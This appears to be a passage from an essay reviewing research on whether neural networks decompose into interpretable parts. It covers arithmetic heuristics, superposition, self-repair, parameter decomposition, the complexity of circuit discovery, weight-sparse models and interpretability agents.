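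Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* attributes this reuse to the limited number of weights available for new abilities. That would be a shortage of space, not a search cost, and the experiments don't distinguish between the two.

The rules and the adder conflict less than they seem to. Some of the 28 neurons respond to every fifth or every tenth sum, and each would look like a narrow rule on its own. Together they carry out one method, in which a group of neurons for each of several cycle lengths, from 2 to 100, computes where the sum falls in that cycle. But Nikankin and colleagues also studied subtraction, multiplication and division, and found that about 45% of the neurons important for each operation were important only for that operation.

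A widely used method can still have gaps. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) found that language models handle carrying with a rule that looks only one digit ahead. In 147 + 255, the tens digits add up to 9, so the hundreds digit depends on a carry from the ones digits, which are two places ahead. The rule works fairly well for two numbers but fails for longer sums.

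### An algorithm that looks like a list of rules

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024) studies a network with 25 million weights that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. A move is legal if it traps a line of the opponent's pieces, and 1,036 patterns on the board can make a move legal. In three of the network's eight layers, the researchers found neurons that detect 75% of these patterns almost perfectly, each for moves on one square. Removing one of the neurons that promote moves usually had little effect, reducing the probability of its move by about 1.5 percentage points on average. The researchers' best guess was that the network has only a collection of independent rules.

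Some commenters weren't convinced. A transformer can't loop over the board square by square, so it has to do many of its checks at once. One commenter pointed out that even a standard circuit for adding numbers in parallel looks like a mass of simple local operations with no visible algorithm, and suggested asking whether a short description could generate the whole list of rules.

*Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, a later study, defines a family of rules, each of which applies when a given number of one player's pieces lie in a given direction before a piece of the other colour. If the network's rules follow this form, a sentence or two could describe them all, even though the network has to store each one separately.

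### Does cheap search favour special cases?

A learner may find a long list of special-case rules before it finds one general method, because each rule improves its score separately. If a general method takes 20 bits to specify and doesn't improve the score until it is complete, a blind search needs up to 1,048,576 tries to find it. A hundred special-case rules of 10 bits each need at most 102,400 tries, and the first one improves the score within 1,024. Together the rules take up 50 times as many bits as the general method, but finding them takes about a tenth as many tries.

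But if the general method consists of two 10-bit halves that each earn credit, the search needs at most 2,048 tries, so the general method is much easier to find than the full set of rules. The search argument can therefore explain either outcome, depending on how much partial credit the general method earns, so narrow rules are weak evidence for it. They do count against the stronger claim that a search that needs few tries must produce general parts.

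Nikankin and colleagues found no sign in Pythia-6.9B that the rules are only a stage in training, later replaced by general parts. They followed the model from step 23,000, when it first became good at arithmetic, to the end of training at step 143,000. The final set of rules formed gradually, and no other method seemed to compete with it.

On a different task, larger models did replace their shortcuts. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison in Language Models*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. One shortcut is to choose the country that appears more often in the training text. This gives the wrong answer here because France appears about three times as often as Brazil. Another shortcut is to always choose the country in a particular position in the question.

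Chan and colleagues trained models with 163 million weights on ordinary text mixed with worked comparisons. The models first relied on how common each name was. When comparisons made up at most 0.01% of the data, the models switched to relying on position and never learned the task. At 0.1%, they went through both shortcuts before learning to compare the values, and at 1% they skipped the position stage. Even late in training, they were more accurate when the right answer was the more common name.

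The OLMo-2 models, which trained on natural text without added comparisons, went through the same stages on questions about the areas of countries. The models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights never got past the position shortcut. The 13-billion model began using the actual values after about 1 trillion tokens, and the 32-billion model after about 400 billion.

These results suggest that greater size and more data help a model get past shortcuts, and that models learn the easiest rules first, as the search argument would predict. However, Chan and colleagues inferred the strategies from the models' answers, not from their circuits. A model that had memorized enough comparisons might give much the same answers as one with a general circuit for comparing values.

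### More features than units

Individual neurons aren't always the right place to look for parts. Neurons in large language models seem to rarely correspond to a single clear feature. One explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by representing each feature with a combination of neurons.

Two units are enough to store three features, A, B and C, if the features point in three evenly spaced directions, like the blades of a fan. The network can then read each feature from the two activities, u₁ and u₂:

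- A = u₁
- B = −0.5 · u₁ + 0.87 · u₂
- C = −0.5 · u₁ − 0.87 · u₂

| Features that are on | u₁ | u₂ | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the next layer turns negative readings into zero, it recovers the features exactly whenever only one is on. When two are on, both readings are too weak, and when all three are on, the information is lost. But if each feature is on for 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more are on for only about 0.03% of inputs.

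The features are real and the network can use them separately, but removing single units wouldn't show that, because removing the first unit erases A and also weakens B and C by a quarter.

### Whole circuits that share units

Circuits can share units too, as long as few circuits are active at once. Bushnaq and Mendel (2024), in *Circuits in Superposition*, worked out how to compress many small networks into one large network. The number that fit depends on the small networks' total number of weights, not units. For example, a layer that connects 1,000 units to 1,000 others has a million weights, and one that connects 10 units to 10 others has 100. If each small network needed its own units, only 100 small networks would fit. Counting weights instead gives a limit of about 10,000, ignoring constants and the need to keep errors small.

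Their original calculation was wrong for networks with several layers, because the errors grew too large from one layer to the next. *Circuits in Superposition 2* (2025) fixes this with a changed construction. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) showed that a network of width d with error-correcting layers can imitate certain sparse logic circuits of width about d^1.5. That is about 32,000 for a network of width 1,000, ignoring logarithmic factors.

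These constructions show what weights can do, but training may not find such weights. *Compressed Computation* (2025) points out that the constructions generally rely on most weights being close to zero, so that each neuron gets little interference from irrelevant inputs. A trained network may not meet that condition.

If trained networks work this way, it could explain why removing a unit from the parity networks often damaged several tasks, and why few neurons matter in every example of a task. The search argument's fourth step would then hold for a method that could find the right combinations of units, but not for one that tested units separately. This explanation needs support from methods that recover the hidden circuits.

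### Networks that compensate for missing parts

An ablation test can miss even a part with its own units if the rest of the network makes up for its loss, as GPT-2's backup heads do for its mover heads. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes similar behaviour between whole layers, where removing one attention layer from a language model caused another layer to compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a method that prepares a network to work with missing units.

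To measure self-repair, researchers compare how much a part adds directly to the score of the right answer with how much the score falls when they remove the part. If a part adds 5 points but removing it lowers the score by only 3, self-repair has made up the other 2.

Some of this repair requires no backup part. *The Hydra Effect* also found that late MLP blocks reduce the score of the most likely word. Suppose they cancel 40% of it, so that a score of 10 becomes 6. Removing a part that contributes 5 points leaves a score of 5, which they reduce to 3. The final score falls by 3 points instead of 5 because the late blocks now subtract 2 points instead of 4.

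Because of normalisation, removing a head can strengthen the right answer even when the head contributes towards it. Before a transformer makes its prediction, it rescales the residual stream to a standard size. Suppose a head contributes 1 in the direction of the right answer and 6 in an irrelevant direction, while the rest of the network contributes 3 and 2 in those directions. The total is (4, 8), and after rescaling to a length of 1, the component towards the right answer is 0.45. Without the head, the total is (3, 2) and that component is 0.83.

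*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports this effect for a head in the last attention layer of Pythia-160M. No later block uses the head's output, so only normalisation could have caused the effect. Setting a head's output to zero may change the size of the residual stream a lot, so replacing the output with typical values instead can avoid part of this problem.

Self-repair is so noisy that its typical size is hard to give. *Explorations of Self-Repair* warns that expressing it as a fraction of a head's direct effect often produces extreme values. If a head adds 0.01 to the score but the score rises by 0.05 when researchers remove it, the repair is 0.06, or 600% of the direct effect.

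Redundancy is easier to measure. When Nikankin and colleagues removed all the neurons for one type of arithmetic rule, accuracy on the prompts it covers fell by only 29 percentage points on average, from about 95%. This was partly because other rules still pushed the model towards the right answer. In cases like this, researchers may have to remove several parts together to find out what each does.

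### Looking for parts in the weights

Parameter decomposition does this systematically. It splits a network's weights into pieces that add up to the original weights, without assuming that parts correspond to neurons or heads. In the later versions, each piece reads one combination of inputs and writes to one combination of outputs.

A small example shows why individual weights can suggest the wrong division. This matrix, with its rows in brackets, doubles each of two inputs:

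[2, 0] [0, 2]

It looks like two separate wires, but it is also the sum of

[1, 1] [1, 1] and [1, −1] [−1, 1]

The first piece responds to x₁ + x₂ and the second to x₁ − x₂. If the two inputs are always equal or exact opposites, each example needs only one of these pieces but would need both wires. So the better division depends on the data.

*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) lists four requirements for a good decomposition:

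1. The pieces add up to the original weights.
2. Any combination of the pieces that an input doesn't need can be absent without changing the output.
3. Each piece is as simple as possible.
4. Each input needs as few pieces as possible.

The second requirement guards against redundancy and self-repair. If a circuit has a backup, the network may still work when either one is removed but fail when both are, so the method has to count at least one of them as needed.

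The first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, appeared in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025). Each of its pieces took up as much memory as the whole network, and the method worked only within a very narrow range of settings. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) switched to much smaller pieces and tested removing random combinations of them. Their method recovered the known parts of several toy networks, including some that the first version couldn't handle.

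In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues then decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. Besides removing pieces at random, they searched for the combinations of removals that would do the most damage. About 10,000 pieces ended up in use, and an average of 205 of them mattered at each position in a text. Many had a recognizable role. One responds to the word "it", and another to words such as "and" and "but". Allowing eight times as many pieces hardly changed the number in use, so the method wasn't just dividing the network into as many pieces as it was allowed.

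Most pieces in the attention layers span several heads. Two of them together make the model attend to the last few words, and cancelling their interaction destroyed this behaviour in every head that showed it clearly. Both pieces matter at more than 96% of positions. The pair looks like a widely reused part that researchers would have missed by studying one head at a time.

But the pieces don't fully reproduce the model. To see how much they miss, Bushnaq and colleagues compared the rebuilt model's loss with the original model's loss at earlier points in its training:

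| Pieces kept | Loss | Share of the original training that gives the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed pieces, with the rest randomly weakened | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with any estimated importance | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with an estimated importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The rebuilt model was also vulnerable to a search for damaging removals. It still produced partly sensible text after 20 steps of this search, but after 160 steps its predictions bore little relation to the original model's. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such a search might not be desirable.

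These results give limited support to the view that a language model can contain separate parts that can't be seen by looking at one neuron at a time. The method rewards decompositions that use few, simple pieces, so finding such pieces isn't surprising by itself. A better test is how well the pieces reproduce the model, and they still leave out a lot of it.

The model is also about 120 times smaller than Llama-3.1-8B. Later work tries to make the method practical for larger networks. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) ties each piece more closely to the information it reads and writes. *Targeted Recovery* saves computation by looking only for the pieces that process a chosen set of data.

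## What this means for the cost of interpreting networks

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a language model with 67 million weights into pieces, about 10,000 of which ended up in use. Whether that number is manageable depends on how long it takes to understand a piece and how much the pieces affect one another.

### A simple cost model

As a rough guide,

total effort = n · e + m · c

where n is the number of distinct parts, e is the effort to understand one part, m is the number of interactions that someone has to check, and c is the effort to check one.

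Suppose a network has 1,000 behaviours, and each uses ten parts in a chain with nine connections. A researcher needs a day to understand a part and 24 minutes, a twentieth of a working day, to check an interaction. With 250 working days in a year, the totals are:

| Network | Parts | Interactions | Working years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each behaviour has its own ten parts | 10,000 | 9,000 | 42 |
| All the behaviours draw on 400 shared parts | 400 | 9,000 | 3.4 |
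| The same 400 parts, but any two may interact | 400 | 79,800 | 18 |
| The same 400 parts, but any two or three may interact | 400 | 10,666,600 | about 2,100 |

Reusing parts makes the work about 12 times shorter here. It doesn't reduce the number of connections, because each behaviour still combines the parts in its own way. In the second row, the connections already take longer than the parts. Two parts interact when removing both has a different effect from what removing each one separately would suggest, as when one is a backup for the other. In the last two rows, these interactions take up nearly all the time.

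A long list of special-case rules makes n large, while a monolithic solution is a single part with an enormous e. The search argument is about the size of the pieces, so it is mainly a reason to expect a small e. Even if all four of its steps were right, n and m could still be huge. Spending a day on each of the 10,000 pieces of that small language model would take 40 working years, and checking all 50 million pairs would take about 10,000 working years. Most pairs probably don't matter, but researchers would still have to find the ones that do.

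### Finding the parts is also a search

The formula leaves out the work of finding the parts. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied how hard this is for simple layered networks, the kind that make up the MLP blocks of transformers. They treated a circuit as a subset of the network's neurons, and called it sufficient if it gives the same answer on its own as the whole network does.

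Suppose a researcher wants a sufficient circuit of at most 20 neurons in a network of 1,000. There are about 3 × 10^41 sets of 20. For a known input, the researcher can quickly check whether a particular set works, but deciding whether any set works is NP-complete, so no method can do it quickly for every network unless every problem in NP has a fast solution. If the circuit has to match the network on all inputs, even checking one candidate can be infeasible, since 60 on/off inputs have 2^60 possible settings.

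These are some of the results:

| What the researcher wants | For known inputs | For all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| A small set of neurons that is sufficient | NP-complete | Harder still, by standard assumptions |
| A small set whose removal changes the answer | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| A small set that changes the answer when given activity from another input | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| A small set that overlaps every sufficient circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |
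| A sufficient circuit and one neuron it can't do without | Fast | Open |
| Neurons that respond to one set of inputs and not another | Fast | Open |

Restricting the problem often doesn't make it easier. The first four tasks stay hard, in a technical sense, even if the network has few layers or the circuit has few neurons. For a circuit of k neurons, this means that the running time of every known method grows with network size at a rate that depends on k. Gradient descent is similarly limited on sparse parity, where the exponent in its running time grows with the number of hidden positions.

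Approximation doesn't help much either. For these tasks, Adolfi and colleagues ruled out fast methods that always come within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest circuit, and fast methods that can come as close as desired in percentage terms. They also ruled out several kinds of method that are allowed to fail occasionally. These results all depend on standard assumptions about which problems are hard.

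The fifth task is easy because it requires much less. If we remove neurons one at a time until none are left, the answer must change at some step, because the full network gives the original answer and we can assume that the empty one doesn't. The circuit just before that step is sufficient, and removing the next neuron makes it insufficient. In a network of 1,000 neurons, we can find such a step in about ten tests by repeatedly halving the range of steps. But the circuit may also contain hundreds of neurons that do nothing useful.

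Adolfi and colleagues suggest that popular methods, which remove components one at a time when doing so does little damage, solve this easier problem. That would explain why they often give interesting results but find circuits that are too large, vary with the settings or fail on new inputs.

Like the learner, a researcher interpreting the network therefore benefits from partial credit. If removing each unit of a circuit weakens a behaviour, the researcher can find the units one at a time. But if any one of three units is enough to maintain the behaviour, removing one or two of them has no effect. A researcher who relies on removal alone may then have to search through about 166 million groups of three in a network of 1,000 units. If other evidence narrows the candidates to 20 units, there are only about a million combinations of any size to test.

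These results concern the worst case, so they don't show that circuits in trained networks are hard to find. People interpreting a network can also use its weights, its gradients and saved copies from earlier in training. If training assembles a network from small pieces, that structure may make the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues accept that some helpful structure could exist but think the experimental evidence is against it. That evidence mostly consists of methods performing poorly, which could also have other causes.

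### Training networks to be readable

Another approach is to train a network so that its circuits are easier to find. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this with small transformers trained on Python code (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

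They tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close quoted text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they pruned the model to the smallest circuit that reached a chosen loss, fixing everything outside the circuit at its average activity. The sparse models' circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those of ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

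The quotation-mark circuit has just nine connections. One unit detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head later finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text.

Gao and colleagues needed roughly a day of a researcher's work to understand each circuit, but they only did this for three tasks, chosen partly because the circuits looked simple. Even these circuits differed a lot in how closely they were connected to the rest of the model. The main components for closing quotations had 41 connections, including the nine in the circuit. Those for remembering a variable's type had 100, and those for counting nested brackets had 283, with another 1,217 from supporting components. In the cost model, sparse training greatly reduced the effort per part, but understanding the interactions could still take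 a lot of work.

The bracket circuit estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text. Two open brackets among ten tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 100 tokens they give 0.02. This suggested that the model would fail to recognize nesting in a long enough list, and it did. Long lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability, which nobody had trained to be readable.

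Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to run. In a model of fixed size, removing more weights makes the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. Larger models improved this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect sparse models ever to be as efficient as ordinary ones.

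They therefore also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activity between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change across, the ordinary model became much more likely to produce the other mark. A second test, on a different task, had a weaker effect. The sparse model could thus serve as a readable guide to the ordinary one, though only these two examples support this so far.

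Small circuits can also be misleading. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained similar models on simple stories and mostly reproduced the reduction in circuit size. But pruning also found a circuit for a nonsense task that the model had no reason to have learned, which was to output "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. This circuit had about 30 nodes and was more than 95% accurate. The sensible task of choosing "he" or "she" needed about ten nodes.

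In another test, the model had to complete sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with a pronoun that matched the first name, in this case "him". Drori pruned the model using only pairs of names with opposite genders, so a circuit could also get the right answer by producing the pronoun opposite to the second name's gender. When the genders matched, the full model still gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81, but many of the pruned circuits gave almost all their probability to the wrong one. Those circuits relied on a rule that the full model wasn't using, which is an example of the gap between known inputs and all inputs that the complexity results describe.

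Drori blames the pruning method, not sparse training. The experiments also set removed nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average activity, which may give larger but more accurate circuits. Gao's team also checked that removing a circuit from the full model severely damaged performance on its task. Still, a circuit's size and accuracy aren't enough to show that the network uses it. One commenter on Drori's post recommended testing many combinations of removals, as parameter decomposition already does.

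### Single weights and ordinary models

A circuit explains what some weights do in one task, but the same weights may do other things elsewhere. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tried to explain individual weights across all the text a model normally handles. They set one weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 short rules that might describe those places, such as "the current word is 'import' or 'from'".

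To test a rule, they let the weight work only where the rule applied and calculated

recovery = 1 − (extra loss that remains) / (extra loss with the weight removed everywhere)

If removing the weight raises the loss by 0.0010, and restoring it where the rule applies leaves an increase of 0.0002, the recovery is 80%. A rule passed if this figure was at least 75%, and if restoring the weight everywhere else recovered no more than 25%. It also had to apply to at most half of the text. They then repeated the test on ten new samples of text and counted the weights that passed reliably:

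| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's ordinary model of the same design | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, an ordinary model | 0.4% |

Drori's two models give the most informative comparison because they have the same design and learned from the same stories. Sparse training made individual weights several times easier to explain, but most of the remaining weights still had no reliable rule. Some may have a simple role that a rule about nearby words can't express. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, so a researcher would still have to work out how it combines with the others to understand what it does.

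Sparse training has to start from scratch, so it can't explain a model that already exists. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, instead rewrite each matrix W of an ordinary model as the product of two matrices that are mostly zeros:

W ≈ A · B

This places a row of new units between the inputs and the outputs, each with only a few connections. For example, connecting each of four inputs to each of four outputs with equal weights takes 16 connections, but a single unit that adds up the inputs and passes the total to every output needs only eight.

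Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small in this way. At first the errors built up from layer to layer and the loss was 3.90. After they adjusted the remaining values, without adding connections, the loss fell to 3.44. A sparse model with as many active weights, trained from scratch on about 140 times as much text, had a loss of 3.45. They also replaced single matrices in models with up to 27 billion weights, which is much easier because errors can't build up.

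This makes sparse circuits far easier to obtain, but their units can still interact. Yan and colleagues found that the new units in the first half of an MLP block often affect one another through the nonlinear step that follows, and they warn against treating every unit as independent. The adjusted model also only approximates the original, and may compute its answers differently even if its loss is similar.

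### How much of the work AI models can do

AI models could reduce both kinds of effort in the cost model. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested this on 84 small transformers trained to follow known programs, so the right explanations were available. They gave an AI agent each circuit's location and some task examples. The agent inspected each component, proposed a role for it, and tested the proposal by changing the component's activity.

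The best of four language models chose the right one of five types of role for 79% of components. Another described the whole task correctly in 83% of cases. The models' detailed descriptions were weaker, scoring at most 0.59 out of 1. The stronger models usually proposed sensible roles but tested them badly, for example with incomplete plans or code that failed. In an ordinary language model, Llama-3-8B, one agent correctly explained eight of the ten components in a circuit for adding three numbers.

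Such agents are hard to score on ordinary models because nobody knows the right answer for certain. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) compared an agent's explanations of six circuits with those human experts had published. The agent seemed competitive, but it had apparently memorized at least one of the published results and could guess others without experiments. The experts weren't always reliable either. They had described one attention head as attending to the previous token, but when Haklay and colleagues checked 150 pieces of ordinary text, that token received the most attention only 42% of the time.

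Newer models have overtaken the ones used in both studies, so these scores probably underestimate what AI can do now. If an agent could do a researcher's eight-hour day of work in one minute, the 3.4 working years in the shared-parts example would shrink to less than two days, and the 2,100 years to about four and a half. Many agents could also work at once.

Errors would then matter more than time. If a behaviour has ten parts, and the explanation of each has an independent 79% chance of being right, all ten explanations will be right only about 9% of the time. Agents that tested their proposals more reliably would help a great deal. But in both studies somebody had already located the circuit, so neither shows how well an agent would do the search that Adolfi's team analysed.

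### The case that no short explanation exists

Some researchers doubt that more effort or better agents would be enough to understand a network. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, argue that understanding requires a compact description, and that some skills may not have one. A player can avoid ever losing at tic-tac-toe by following three rules. But people have written instruction books for Go for centuries without capturing what the best players know, and any short list of rules leaves a lot out.

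Much of what a capable network learns is arbitrary detail about the world. No general principle would let anyone work out, for example, that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often carry them. Lillicrap and Kording therefore recommend studying how networks learn, since the training code fits on a few pages. They don't rule out that someone will eventually find a useful description of a trained network.

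This is a good argument against expecting a short explanation of a whole network, but a weaker one against modularity. A list of unrelated facts has no short description, but its entries are separate. In the cost model, knowledge like this makes n large and leaves m small. A skill like Go would be the serious difficulty for modularity if it depends on a great many rules that also modify one another.

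Hendrycks and Hiscott make a broader case in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by following individual molecules. They doubt that anyone could explain the behaviour of an advanced model, whose weights fill terabytes, in about a paragraph. If that were possible, they say, the model could probably be far smaller. A shorter description would also leave out rare cases, where the dangers often are.

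Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to a poor track record. A team at DeepMind spent months studying one circuit in a model with 70 billion weights, and its explanation became less accurate when the format of the questions changed slightly. DeepMind later gave less priority to sparse autoencoders, which had done worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful requests. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to study patterns of activity across many neurons at once, which researchers can use to control a model without knowing its circuits.

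The point about length assumes that one person has to hold the whole explanation in mind. Engineers understand operating systems that no one could summarize in a paragraph, because they can study one component at a time. That works only if the components interact in limited ways, so the disagreement is partly about m. The bracket circuit is a small counterexample to the point about rare cases, because understanding it revealed a failure that also occurred in ordinary models.

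The track record is harder to dismiss, because the successes since 2025 involve small models, simple tasks or single matrices. Gao and colleagues say that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. Partial understanding could still be useful. *Understanding AI from the Inside* distinguishes "ambitious" interpretability, which aims at a complete account of a model, from "pragmatic" interpretability, which aims to improve safety on particular tasks. Gao's team similarly suggests training a bridged sparse model only on important behaviour such as deception, which would leave fewer parts to understand.

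### When a failed search counts as evidence

Defenders of modularity can reply that the parts exist but the tools have failed to detect them. The best support for this is the microprocessor study that Furman cites, because engineers know the chip's whole design. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied popular neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip with separate modules for storing numbers, doing arithmetic and decoding instructions.

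"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes an experiment that removed each of a simulated chip's 3,510 transistors in turn and checked whether the chip could still start three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. The remaining 385 were each needed for only one or two of the games. The transistors carry out simple functions, such as addition, that the games use differently, so it would be a mistake to conclude that a transistor needed only for Donkey Kong is specialized for that game.

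Other methods did little better. Some transistors' activity was closely related to the brightness of the last pixel drawn, although they had no direct role in setting it. An analysis of the whole chip's activity identified its clock and the signal for reading or writing memory, but not how it processes instructions. One method for tracing influence correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, where the chip keeps the results of arithmetic, but missed the accumulator's effect on the registers.

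So a system can be thoroughly modular without appearing so in standard tests. This is partly because parts are reused, and removing a part of the chip that every game needs stops every game. Jonas and Kording suggest that they would have learned more from the removal experiment if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation, such as one addition. Interpretability researchers can do something like this by choosing narrow tasks. They also have better access to a network's gradients than neuroscientists have to anything similar in a brain.

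Tools for interpreting neural networks can miss similar things. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested cross-layer transcoders, a popular tool, on a toy network whose logic the researchers knew. The tool could replace a circuit of several steps with a sum of one-step circuits that gave the same answers. There is also evidence that researchers gave up on some simple tools too early. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that neurons in MLP blocks can describe a computation about as sparsely as features from sparse autoencoders. Researchers had adopted sparse autoencoders because neurons seemed too hard to interpret.

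But a defender could use this reply to explain away any failure, which would make modularity impossible to refute. Furman's hypothesis has the same problem. Successes can also mislead, as Drori's nonsense circuit shows. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) points out that sparse autoencoder features are only one way to divide up a model's activity, so finding one tidy division doesn't show that the network is organized that way.

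Researchers can make the claim testable by first trying a method on networks whose structure they know. Suppose the method finds parts in 90% of networks that have them, and wrongly reports parts in 10% of networks that don't. If a new network is equally likely to be modular or not, and the method finds no parts, the probability that the network is modular falls from 50% to 10%. If the method detects parts in only 30% of modular networks, the same result lowers the probability only to about 44%. The microprocessor study suggests that many familiar methods are closer to the second case.

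The test networks also have to resemble the ones researchers want to understand. The circuits in Khan's benchmark have fewer than two components on average, and they follow programs that people wrote. A method could do well on them and still miss a circuit of thousands of neurons that also belong to other circuits.
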